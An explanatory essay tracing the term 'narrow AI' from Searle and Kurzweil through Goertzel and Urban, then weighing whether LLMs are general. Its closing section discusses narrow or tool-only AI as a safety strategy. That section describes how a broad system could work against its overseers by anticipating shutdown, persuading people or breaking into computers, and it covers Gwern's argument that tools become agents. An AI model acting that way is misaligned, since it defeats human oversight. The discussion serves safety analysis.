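# Narrow AI: what the term means, and whether large language models have outgrown it

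## Where the term "narrow AI" came from and what it means

Narrow AI, or artificial narrow intelligence (ANI), is artificial intelligence that performs one task or works in one domain, however well it does so. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess. An email spam filter is also narrow AI. It may get better at sorting wanted messages from unwanted ones as it learns a user's preferences, but that learning won't enable it to translate letters or plan a route.

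The contrasting term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI with broad ability across tasks and domains. Definitions differ, but most require human-level ability or better. People argue about the line between narrow AI and AGI because of large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train mainly to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. A single LLM can write code, translate text and summarise a contract, and some researchers hold that LLMs are already general.

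The term "narrow AI" is much younger than the field. The timeline *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* records that when John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer study of "artificial intelligence" in 1955, they conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. Most researchers later settled into work on specific tasks, and by the early 2000s those who still cared about the original, general aim wanted a word for what everyone else was doing. One candidate was "weak AI", but it already had a different meaning in philosophy.

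### Searle's weak and strong AI

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) distinguished two claims about computers and the mind. Weak AI is the claim that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, for instance because it lets researchers state and test hypotheses more precisely. Strong AI is the claim that a computer with the right program "really is a mind", that it literally understands things, and that its program explains how human cognition works. Both are claims rather than kinds of system, so nobody can build a weak AI in Searle's sense. Searle had no objection to the weak claim, and his paper argues against the strong one.

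The test case was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories set in restaurants. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The program could correctly answer whether he ate the hamburger, although the story never says, because the programmers had given it background information about restaurants. Supporters of strong AI, as Searle describes them, held that the program understood the story and that its workings explained how people understand stories.

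Searle replies with the Chinese room thought experiment. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of English rules for matching symbols to other symbols only by their shape. The people outside call one batch a story and another batch questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. With good enough rules, his answers would look exactly like a native speaker's, yet he would not understand a word of Chinese. Since he does everything the computer does, he concludes that the computer does not understand either.

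Critics at Berkeley objected that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still know no Chinese. One version of the objection survives this reply by holding that the man now has a second subsystem inside him that understands Chinese. Searle thought the only reason to believe in this subsystem was that it produces the right answers, and the dispute was about whether right answers are enough.

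Whoever wins that argument, breadth plays no part in it. Schank's program was about as narrow as a program can be, and its admirers credited it with understanding all the same. Searle, for his part, wrote that nothing depended on the details of Schank's work and that the same argument would apply to "any Turing machine simulation of human mental phenomena", which is to say to any program, however wide its range. Having a mind and having a wide range are separate properties, and all four combinations are at least conceivable:

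|  | Works in one domain | Works in many domains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has no mind | A spam filter; Schank's program as Searle saw it | A machine that could do any office job and understand nothing |
| Has a mind | Schank's program as its admirers saw it | A human being |

### Kurzweil's "narrow" and "strong"

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" in a different sense, as the opposite of "narrow AI". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that Kurzweil was contrasting the two terms this way by about 2002. Kurzweil had already described AI in terms of its range in a 1991 interview, which TechRadar revisited 35 years later. He said the systems of the day "emulate human intelligence within a narrow domain".

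Kurzweil defined narrow and strong AI in *Long Live AI* (2005), an essay for Forbes that August. Treder (2005), in *Advanced Human Intelligence*, reprinted the key passages the same month. Narrow AI is "machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks", and Kurzweil's examples were programs that route emails and phone calls, diagnose heart disease, land aeroplanes and make investment decisions for a trillion dollars' worth of funds. He argued that AI had already succeeded, so thoroughly that civilisation would grind to a halt if the software stopped, and he did not mean "narrow" as a criticism. Strong AI is machine intelligence "with the full range of human intelligence". Kurzweil expected that $1,000 would buy hardware powerful enough for strong AI by around 2020.

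The book that followed, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), has a long section called "Robotics: Strong AI". That section includes "A Narrow AI Sampler", which covers uses ranging from the military to medicine, finance and sports. The book also has a section called "Kurzweil's Chinese Room" among its replies to critics who doubt that a computer can be conscious. So Kurzweil knew Searle's argument and still used the phrase "strong AI" in his own way.

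Kurzweil also thought that AI was becoming less narrow. In the opening chapter, *The Six Epochs*, he wrote that "the once narrow applications of computer intelligence are gradually broadening", and he listed reading electrocardiograms, flying planes, controlling weapons and making credit decisions. The list is decent evidence that AI was spreading into more fields, but much weaker evidence that any one program was covering more of them, since the software that read electrocardiograms did not also fly planes. He added that such systems increasingly combined several types of AI, which is more relevant to the breadth of a single system, but he gave no example there.

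### How AGI got its name

*Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by the University of Maryland physicist Mark Gubrud, contains the earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence." Gubrud warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off a new arms race. He applied the term to systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that could replace human intelligence in almost any phase of industrial or military operations, such as running a mine or planning a battle. He argued that countries had always been limited in how fast they could arm themselves because people tire and go home, and that a general replacement for the human brain would remove this limit.

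Gubrud added that such systems need not be "conscious" or have any other ability their work did not require. His AGI only has to be in the right-hand column of the table above, and its row makes no difference to the arms race.

AI researchers did not notice the paper and got the term another way, which Goertzel describes as "fairly undramatic". Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing on approaches to powerful AI with broad capabilities. The working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would annoy people. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less. He learned only some years later that Gubrud had already used the term.

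The editors chose not to use Kurzweil's term "strong AI" for two reasons. First, the natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", and it seemed needlessly insulting to call existing systems weak when Deep Blue was "a rather strong chess player". Kurzweil avoided this by pairing "strong" with "narrow", but the editors found the pairing awkward. Second, philosophers already used "strong AI" for Searle's thesis that the right program makes a mind. Goertzel summarizes this thesis a little loosely, as the claim that any system behaving as if it has a mind should be assumed to have one, but readers could have confused the two meanings of "strong AI" either way.

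The editors kept Kurzweil's other term, "narrow AI". A passage from their book, reproduced in *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, contrasts AGI with "narrow AI" research, which aims at programs for specific tasks such as playing chess, diagnosing diseases or driving cars. The editors reckoned that such research made up most AI work at the time. Proulx (2007), summarising a journal article in which Goertzel responded to Kurzweil's book, reports the same use of "narrow AI" for research on narrowly defined problems. The modern pair of terms therefore combines Kurzweil's adjective with Legg's phrase. Some reference works simplify this history. *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, a page on IBM's website (Bergmann and Downie, 2024), credits "narrow AI" to Goertzel, although by Goertzel's own account Kurzweil was already using it.

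Sources disagree on the book's date. Goertzel gives 2005, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky cited it in 2011 as a 2006 volume, and Bergmann and Downie say 2007. Goertzel was writing from memory, so one of the later years is probably right for the printed book. The name is older, dating from around 2002.

The two definitions of "narrow" differ on whether performance matters. Kurzweil's requires a narrow system to equal or beat people at its task. In Goertzel and Pennachin's book, the distinction depends on whether a system can learn to solve problems it had no information about when its makers built it. By that definition, a poor chess program and a brilliant one are equally narrow, because neither can learn to do any other task.

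Goertzel also acknowledged a problem with the word "general" in his own term. He wrote that "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general", because every actual system has limits and handles some kinds of problem better than others. He still thought the word was usable, since some systems are plainly more general than others, and in a paper for a 2010 conference he formally defined how general an intelligence is, as distinct from how intelligent it is. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, went further in 2022 and wanted to drop the term "AGI" altogether. He argued that human intelligence is itself very specialised, and that people fail to notice only because the tasks they can think of are the ones they can grasp.

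If Goertzel is right, narrow and general are regions on a scale, and somebody has to decide where to draw the line between them. This hardly mattered in 2002, because Deep Blue and a human are so far apart on any such scale that almost any line would separate them.

### Urban's three classes

The acronym ANI reached a mass audience through Tim Urban's blog, Wait But Why. On 22 January 2015 he published the first part of *The AI Revolution*, which expanded Kurzweil's two terms into three successive stages of AI. The first is ANI. The second is AGI, which matches people across virtually all intellectual work. The third is artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", as quoted in Santa Cruz Works' *AI News*.

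Urban defined the first stage, ANI, as AI that "equals or exceeds human intelligence or efficiency at a specific thing", under the heading *Where We Are Currently*. This is Kurzweil's sentence from 2005, except that Urban added "or efficiency" and changed "specific tasks" to "a specific thing". Like Kurzweil, Urban listed examples of narrow AI that readers already depend on without noticing, including anti-lock brakes, spam filters, Amazon's recommendations, Google Translate and the best players of chess, checkers and backgammon.

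Urban went beyond Kurzweil's definition and described the harm ANI could and couldn't do. He wrote that a faulty narrow system could knock out a power grid or set off a market panic like the Flash Crash of 2010, which briefly wiped out a trillion dollars of market value, but could not threaten humanity's existence. He saw narrow AI as more important for what it was leading to, writing that each new system adds "another brick onto the road to AGI and ASI".

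The posts spread quickly. On the day the second part appeared, Ryan, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, put the first part's social media shares at 22,000 and predicted that the series would be the standard popular introduction to AI risk for years. Jason Kottke (2015) shared it with his blog's readers on 4 February in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*. In June the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with risks from AI, published a recommendation by Melody Guan (2015), *Wait But Why*, which called the series "a perfect primer for the layperson". Ten years later the acronym was ordinary vocabulary. In fall 2025 the Cato Institute published a review of Kurzweil's latest book that explained "artificial narrow intelligence (ANI)" with the examples of spam filters, website recommendations and Siri. All three are on Urban's list, though that doesn't prove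 the reviewer got the term from him.

Luke Muehlhauser's *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (2015) is the most careful reading of the posts. Muehlhauser then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe. He broadly agreed with Urban but made corrections, two of which concern ANI.

Muehlhauser pointed out that matching or exceeding human performance is the goal of narrow AI, and that many narrow systems don't reach it. In May 2015 computers reliably beat people at chess but not at Go. He expected that to change soon, and in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Google Translate is a clearer example. Urban had called it a "classic ANI", but Muehlhauser judged that billions of dollars of effort had not yet produced a system as good as a mid-level human translator. If he was right, the Google Translate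 of 2015 was not ANI by Urban's own definition, which is absurd. It makes more sense to drop the performance standard and use "narrow" only to describe a system's range.

A second fault in the wording Kurzweil and Urban share is that, taken literally, it counts AGI as narrow AI, because a machine that could do everything a person can would also equal human intelligence at specific tasks. Readers assume the definition means only specific tasks, and later summaries tend to state this limit. *The Path to Superintelligent AI* (2025), a blog post that retells Urban's series, says that narrow systems excel at specific tasks "but lack general capabilities".

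Muehlhauser also disputed Urban's image of narrow advances as bricks in a single road to AGI. He argued that many of them, and "probably most, depending on how you count", will contribute nothing to AGI. A method does well for a while, then turns out to be a dead end, and a different method overtakes it even on the original task. This was his general reading of the history of AI, and he did not count cases. If he is right, Urban's image is misleading, and we can infer little about how far off AGI is from the amount of narrow AI in the world. Some narrow task could still lead to AGI, and one productive line of work would be enough. In 2015, text prediction, the task on which LLMs start their training, would have looked to most people like one more narrow problem.

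### How "weak" came to mean "narrow"

Goertzel had foreseen the confusion. Once Kurzweil and others used "strong AI" to mean a machine with the full range of human abilities, people were bound to use "weak AI" to mean a machine with a small range. This is probably how "weak AI", Searle's term for a thesis about the study of the mind, became a label for chess programs.

Reference works now treat "weak AI" and "narrow AI" as synonyms. Wikipedia's article *Artificial general intelligence* describes "weak AI (or narrow AI)" as able to solve one specific problem but lacking general cognitive abilities. It notes that some academic sources use "weak AI" more broadly, for any program that lacks consciousness or a mind like a human's. This second sense keeps Searle's concern with minds but applies the phrase to programs, whereas he applied it to a claim about them.

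A guide to Kurzweil from Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, also equates "narrow" with "weak" and gives chatbots and self-driving systems as examples. But it reserves "strong" for AI that exceeds the human mind, which Urban calls ASI. Kurzweil's "strong AI" therefore falls into a middle category between the guide's "weak" and "strong".

The mixture does some harm. Someone who reads that a chatbot is "only weak AI" may be hearing that it has a limited range, or that it has no mind, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A chatbot that passes a law exam and debugs software has shown breadth, and Searle would say it has shown nothing about understanding. The senses in circulation are these:

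| Term | Who uses it this way | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak AI | Searle | The thesis that computers are useful tools for studying the mind |
| Weak AI | *Artificial general intelligence*, Shortform | The same as narrow AI |
| Strong AI | Searle | The thesis that a suitably programmed computer has a mind |
| Strong AI | Kurzweil | A machine with the full range of human intelligence |
| Strong AI | Shortform | AI that exceeds the human mind |
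| Narrow AI, ANI | Kurzweil, as Treder quotes him; Urban | AI that equals or exceeds people at a specific task |
| Narrow AI | Goertzel and Pennachin, in *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* | Programs for specific tasks, with no standard of performance |
| AGI | Gubrud | AI that can replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation, conscious or not |
| AGI | Goertzel and Pennachin, in *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* | AI that solves varied problems and learns to solve ones its makers did not foresee |
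| ASI | Urban | AI far better than the best humans in practically every field |

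## The main views on whether large language models are narrow or general

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released the LLM GPT-6 Astra and suggested that AGI may have arrived or be imminent. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quoted Brockman calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

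Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. That seems a fair description of the briefing, but people were debating whether LLMs are narrow or general long before Astra, and with better arguments. The debate has four main positions.

### LLMs are already general

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, argued in 2023 that LLMs were already general, though they were far weaker then than they are now. It defines a narrow system as one that performs a single task, or a set of tasks fixed in advance, for which engineers explicitly trained it. By this definition, adding tasks to the set doesn't make the system general, because engineers still choose them in advance.

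An LLM is different because a user can describe a new task in the prompt. For example, a user can define "equiantonyms", a made-up word for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, and ask for some. A user can also give a few worked examples and let the model infer the task. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model picks up the task from the prompt, not from its training data. The possible tasks then include any that someone can describe, not only those in the training data.

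Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also pointed to the range of topics, languages and media that LLMs handle, but admitted that the models invented citations and got simple sums wrong. They compared LLMs to ENIAC, the 1945 computer, which was slow and unreliable by later standards but was general-purpose in a way that earlier calculating machines weren't.

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues went further, arguing that LLMs have general intelligence if individual humans do. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, they first removed requirements that no person meets, such as never being wrong or mastering every field. They then sorted the evidence into three tiers, from lowest to highest: adequate conversation; gold-medal olympiad performance and PhD-level problem solving in several fields; and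 revolutionary scientific discovery. They judged that LLMs had reached the first two, and few humans reach the third.

They judge machines by behaviour, as we judge each other. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a big enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test without intelligence, so how a system produces its answers matters. This is a good objection to defining intelligence by behaviour, but a weaker objection to a claim about breadth, because a table that could answer everything would have an enormous range even without intelligence.

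Another commenter, Daniel Story, found a problem that does concern breadth. Chen and colleagues define AGI as doing almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. When critics point out that some of those tasks involve moving a body, Chen and colleagues call the objection anthropocentric bias, even though their own definition is based on what humans can do.

### LLMs still fall short

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replied that general intelligence has always meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, and that high test scores don't establish it. Developers increasingly train models on the tests or close imitations of them, and performance can then drop in slightly different settings. They cite research on medical AI in which models became unstable after minor changes, yet kept answering accurately when key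 inputs were missing, probably because they weren't using those inputs.

They also describe an experiment in which people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident verdicts. Comparing only the final ratings would therefore miss a difference that would matter in a new case.

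Two of their other remarks are less convincing. One was that LLM proofs of open problems, including some posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, mostly recombined known techniques, and that some of these problems had stayed open because they were obscure. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems, and Fried reports that it helped to improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. Mathematicians have studied prime gaps for well over a century, so that problem wasn't obscure. It is harder to rule out that Astra mostly recombined known techniques, but human mathematicians do a lot of that too.

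The other remark was that LLMs struggle with long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in March 2025 that the best models could complete tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, and that this length had been doubling about every seven months. The limit was therefore already rising quickly before the remark appeared. METR only required models to succeed half the time, though, so the complaint about reliability still stands. The proofs are all mathematics and METR's tasks were mostly software work, so neither measures breadth across all domains.

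Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* reports objections that two AGI researchers added in September 2026. Joscha Bach said that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet, or use so much computing power on the simplest question. Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, found that it did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Most definitions of AGI require human-level ability, so doing what Goertzel can do, but faster, is an odd reason to deny that a system is AGI. The missing spark is a more serious complaint, but it is one user's impression. Bach's objection is about how efficiently a system learns, and Chollet's tests, discussed below, are directly relevant to it.

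### Breadth and skill are separate scales

Some of this disagreement goes away if breadth and skill each get their own scale. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed a grid called "Levels of AGI". Its rows show performance, meaning how a system compares with people who have the relevant skill. Its columns show generality, meaning the range of tasks on which the system reaches that standard. These are some of their placements, as of September 2023:

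| Level | Standard | Narrow | General |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing online piecework |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri; LLMs writing short essays | None yet |
| 3: Expert | Top 10% of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
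| 4: Exceptional | Top 1% of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, a modern chess engine | None yet; this would be ASI |

Chess engines are easy to classify as narrow. Stockfish ranks a level above Deep Blue because it beats every human player, but its extra skill at chess doesn't make it general.

An LLM's rating depends on how well it does on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT "competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "emerging" at mathematics, factual accuracy and most other things, so they rated it Level 1 General overall. Such models also appear in the narrow column at Level 2, for the few tasks they did well.

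The grid is flawed because its bottom row, Level 0, isn't a level of performance. Morris and colleagues put the calculator there because they don't count it as AI, but it is better at arithmetic than any human, which ought to put it at Level 5.

They criticised Agüera y Arcas and Norvig for calling LLMs AGI on breadth alone, without enough regard to how well the models performed. But both sides put the LLMs of 2023 in the general column, and Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas also treats the level of intelligence as separate from generality. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about terminology, namely whether a system in the upper rows of that column should be called AGI.

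Astra can't be placed on the grid. The rating depends on "most" cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues say that a firm classification would need a standard set of tasks, which they discuss but don't provide.

### No intelligence is general

Yann LeCun's complaint that human intelligence is itself specialised is now a full argument in a paper he co-wrote, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). The paper argues that it is circular to define generality by what humans can do and then hold up humans as the model of it. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, but he is bad at chess compared with ordinary software. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive and at little else.

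They add a mathematical argument from the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method works best on every problem. A system that spreads finite energy over unlimited tasks will have almost none for each. They therefore expect specialized systems to outperform general ones, and argue that we should use different AIs for protein folding and laundry.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already answered LeCun in December 2025, after LeCun dismissed general intelligence on a podcast. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he claimed that the brain's design could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thought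 the same of current large AI models. He also found it remarkable that a brain evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

Goldfeder and colleagues respond that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is true, and Goertzel conceded as much about his own term. But the No Free Lunch theorem covers every conceivable problem, including those with no pattern to learn, while the problems people care about share a great deal of structure. The theorem therefore rules out universal intelligence but not general intelligence.

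Their own proposed goal is an AI that can adapt to beat humans at any task humans can do, and also learn useful tasks that humans can't. Most people would call such a system general. If "narrow" covered Deep Blue, Carlsen and this future system alike, we would need new terms to distinguish them.

### Does training on one objective make a system narrow?

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, puts LLMs in the same class as chess programs and translation software, and calls "general purpose" a misleading marketing term. Rehak argues that an LLM statistically recombines its training text and returns something for any prompt, so a user needs a lot of background knowledge to tell whether the answer is useful. An LLM can indeed accept a question without being able to answer it. But Rehak describes AGI as having consciousness and emotions, and under that definition, evidence about tasks could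 never show that an LLM is general.

Agüera y Arcas told Musser that predicting text, the objective LLMs are first trained on, is unlike other single tasks because doing it well takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar. For instance, a system that can do physics will be better at predicting the next line of a worked physics problem. The objective determines what training rewards, but a system may have to learn many different things to earn that reward. This seems right, and it means that a system trained on a single objective isn't necessarily narrow.

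However, developers now also train LLMs directly on work such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. By Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, skill at a task that engineers explicitly trained a model to do is weak evidence of generality. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, suspects that Astra does best in such areas and will have many problems with open-ended, real-world work.

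Researchers could test whether an LLM is narrow or general by comparing its scores on tasks its developers trained it for with its scores on tasks they didn't. They would choose tasks that people find equally hard, including some with no answer key. If the model did about as well on the untrained tasks, its training objective would hardly matter. If it did much worse, it would look more like a very large collection of narrow skills. Only the developers can easily run this experiment, because outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on.

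### Does generality require efficient learning?

The AI researcher François Chollet distinguishes skill from intelligence. Skill is how well a system does a task. Intelligence, in the 2019 definition that Goldfeder and colleagues quote, is "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. Chollet separates the two because developers can give a system skill through built-in knowledge or enough training data. Two people may play chess equally well, one after a hundred games and the other after ten thousand, but we would expect the first to learn a new game faster.

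Chen and colleagues reject this requirement. In a passage quoted in the comments on Daily Nous, they say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. This is true of chess, but generality also involves learning new games, and someone who needs ten years for each one will not learn many.

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests try to measure learning by using problems that a system hasn't seen before. The first two versions consist of visual puzzles. Henry, Wexler and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, introduced a version made of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a way to reach it. Humans can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *Results*, from the foundation that runs the tests, includes these scores from 2026:

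| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
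| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The best models have solved the tests. But Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, can do most of the puzzles and almost none of the games, so success with one kind of unfamiliar problem doesn't guarantee success with another.

Scores also depend heavily on the test set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its reasoning between steps. OpenAI gave the higher figure in its launch announcement. That figure is arguably the fairer comparison, because a person playing the games doesn't forget their reasoning between moves, but the gap still shows how much Astra's learning depends on the memory engineers provide.

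Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. But before it played the games, it had been through OpenAI's largest training run, which according to Fried used more than 100,000 of the specialised chips called GPUs. Whether Astra learns efficiently depends on whether that training counts. Bach counts it, and by that measure LLMs are extremely inefficient. If only learning after training counts, the best models now learn new tasks efficiently, at least in small games.

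Lukas Donkers, a developer of the games, warned in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that solving them would not prove AGI, but that we could be confident AGI had not arrived while they remained unsolved. So the games are no longer evidence against LLMs, but they are not proof in their favour either. A test of longer and messier learning would be more convincing. For example, a model and a new employee could spend several weeks learning the same unfamiliar job from the same instruction, then be tested a month later on what they had retained.

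Practice can also undermine this kind of test. The winners of the 2025 ARC contest needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2, which is close to what Chollet had in mind by skill gained through heavy training. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this year's winner scored 91.25%.

### Do uneven abilities count against generality?

Results from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, suggest that a general model need not be mediocre at everything. In 2024 two specialist systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025 general LLMs from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five problems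 and scored 35, enough for gold, working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. Google DeepMind's preparation of its general model was partly specialised, since it included a selection of good worked solutions and some tips on olympiad problems.

Protein structure is a better case for specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins and which set a new standard of accuracy. They expect a general model to fall short of such a specialist unless it develops specialised parts of its own, and note that some large models already use different subsets of their parameters for different queries. Such a model can still do all the tasks it routes to those subsets, so having specialised parts doesn't make it narrow.

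Specialist models have also done well at forecasting tropical cyclones. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast (2023) and GenCast (2024) on decades of weather records, and both predicted cyclone tracks more accurately than the conventional models of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

The protein and hurricane cases support Goldfeder and colleagues' view, but the olympiad case counts against it. None of these cases shows that LLMs are narrow, because a general system doesn't have to be the best at anything. For example, a family doctor has a broader practice than a heart surgeon despite being worse at heart surgery.

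Unpredictable failure is a more serious problem than coming second. People's abilities are uneven too, but we usually know roughly where a colleague's competence ends. Quattrociocchi and colleagues complain that models are brittle, meaning that a model may handle one case and then fail on another that looks almost the same. Independent testers could measure how common this is by drawing tasks from many occupations, repeating each one with small changes, and publishing the worst results alongside the average. They would also have to agree beforehand on how many weak areas a general system may have, since Morris and colleagues require a given standard on most tasks, not all.

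The testers would also need a rule about tools. An LLM that uses a weather model can forecast hurricanes very well, just as an accountant with a calculator can do sums very well. It seems reasonable to allow both, as long as the testers credit the score to the combination and also score the LLM without tools.

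## Building narrow AI instead of AGI as a safety strategy

Some AI researchers want developers to keep building narrow systems and hold off on AGI, at least until somebody knows how to keep AGI under human control. They reason that a system would need broad knowledge to work against the people who run it. It would have to take into account that they can switch it off, predict what they will notice, and find a way to act, such as writing a persuasive message or breaking into a computer. A system that learns from only one domain is unlikely to learn any of this. Narrow systems are also easier to test, because testers know what inputs to expect and what a good output looks like. And much of what people hope to get from AI is solutions to specific problems, some of which narrow systems solve very well.

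The usual example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Researchers can check its predictions against shapes measured in the laboratory. Two of its developers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. It is hard to see how AlphaFold could deceive anyone, since it learned from protein data and can output only protein structures.

The claim about benefits is the weakest part of the argument. Protein structure prediction had a precise goal and a large public archive of correct answers to train on. Running a school has neither, so narrow AI would probably deliver much more in some fields than in others.

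### Domain, action and capability

People who want to "keep AI narrow" may have any of three restrictions in mind. Developers can restrict a system's domain, meaning the range of tasks it can handle. They can rule out independent action, so that the system only answers or advises and a person decides what to do. Or they can limit its capability, meaning how good it is at whatever it does. A system can have one of these restrictions without the others:

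| System | Narrow domain? | No independent action? | Limited capability? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold | Yes | Yes; it outputs a predicted structure | No; it far outperforms people at this task |
| An LLM that only answers questions | No | Yes | No, unless its developer holds it back |
| A coding agent built on an LLM | Only in its intended use | No; it writes, runs and changes programs | No |

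AlphaFold is narrow and doesn't act on its own, so we can't tell from its good record which of these restrictions makes it safe. Automated trading programs are more informative because they are narrow but do act on their own. In 2012 a faulty one cost the firm Knight Capital hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour. That was a disaster for the firm, but the program had no way to resist the people who shut it down.

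Coding agents are a difficult case for this strategy, because giving a general system a narrow job does not make the system narrow. A company may sell a coding agent for one job, but the LLM inside it can also discuss law, psychology and computer security, and a program can do almost anything a computer can do.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed restricting only an AI's independent action. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* criticised the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for assuming that AGI would be an agent with its own goals. Karnofsky modelled his alternative on Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. If the user dislikes the route, they can change the settings or ignore it.

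Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by their instructions. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows a person the calculation, including the likely side effects and the alternatives. His definition did not limit how broad or capable a tool could be. He thought programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all modern software, and that a "tool-AGI" built this way could be extremely useful without having any reason to trick people.

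LLMs only partly fit this description. Developers can easily limit an LLM to showing its output on a screen, but they can't find a separate step inside it that scores the options. The restriction is also easy to remove, because someone can turn the LLM into an agent with a fairly short program that carries out whatever it suggests and reports back the result.

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will have strong reasons to remove the human role in decisions made with AI. One reason is speed. If a person accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, better software cannot make the process more than twice as fast. People may also stop adding anything useful. When humans and chess programs first played as teams, the humans chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 human errors, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided the games.

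Gwern also argued that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to spend on a problem. An agent can always restrict itself to giving advice, so with enough experience to learn when acting is unhelpful, the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool.

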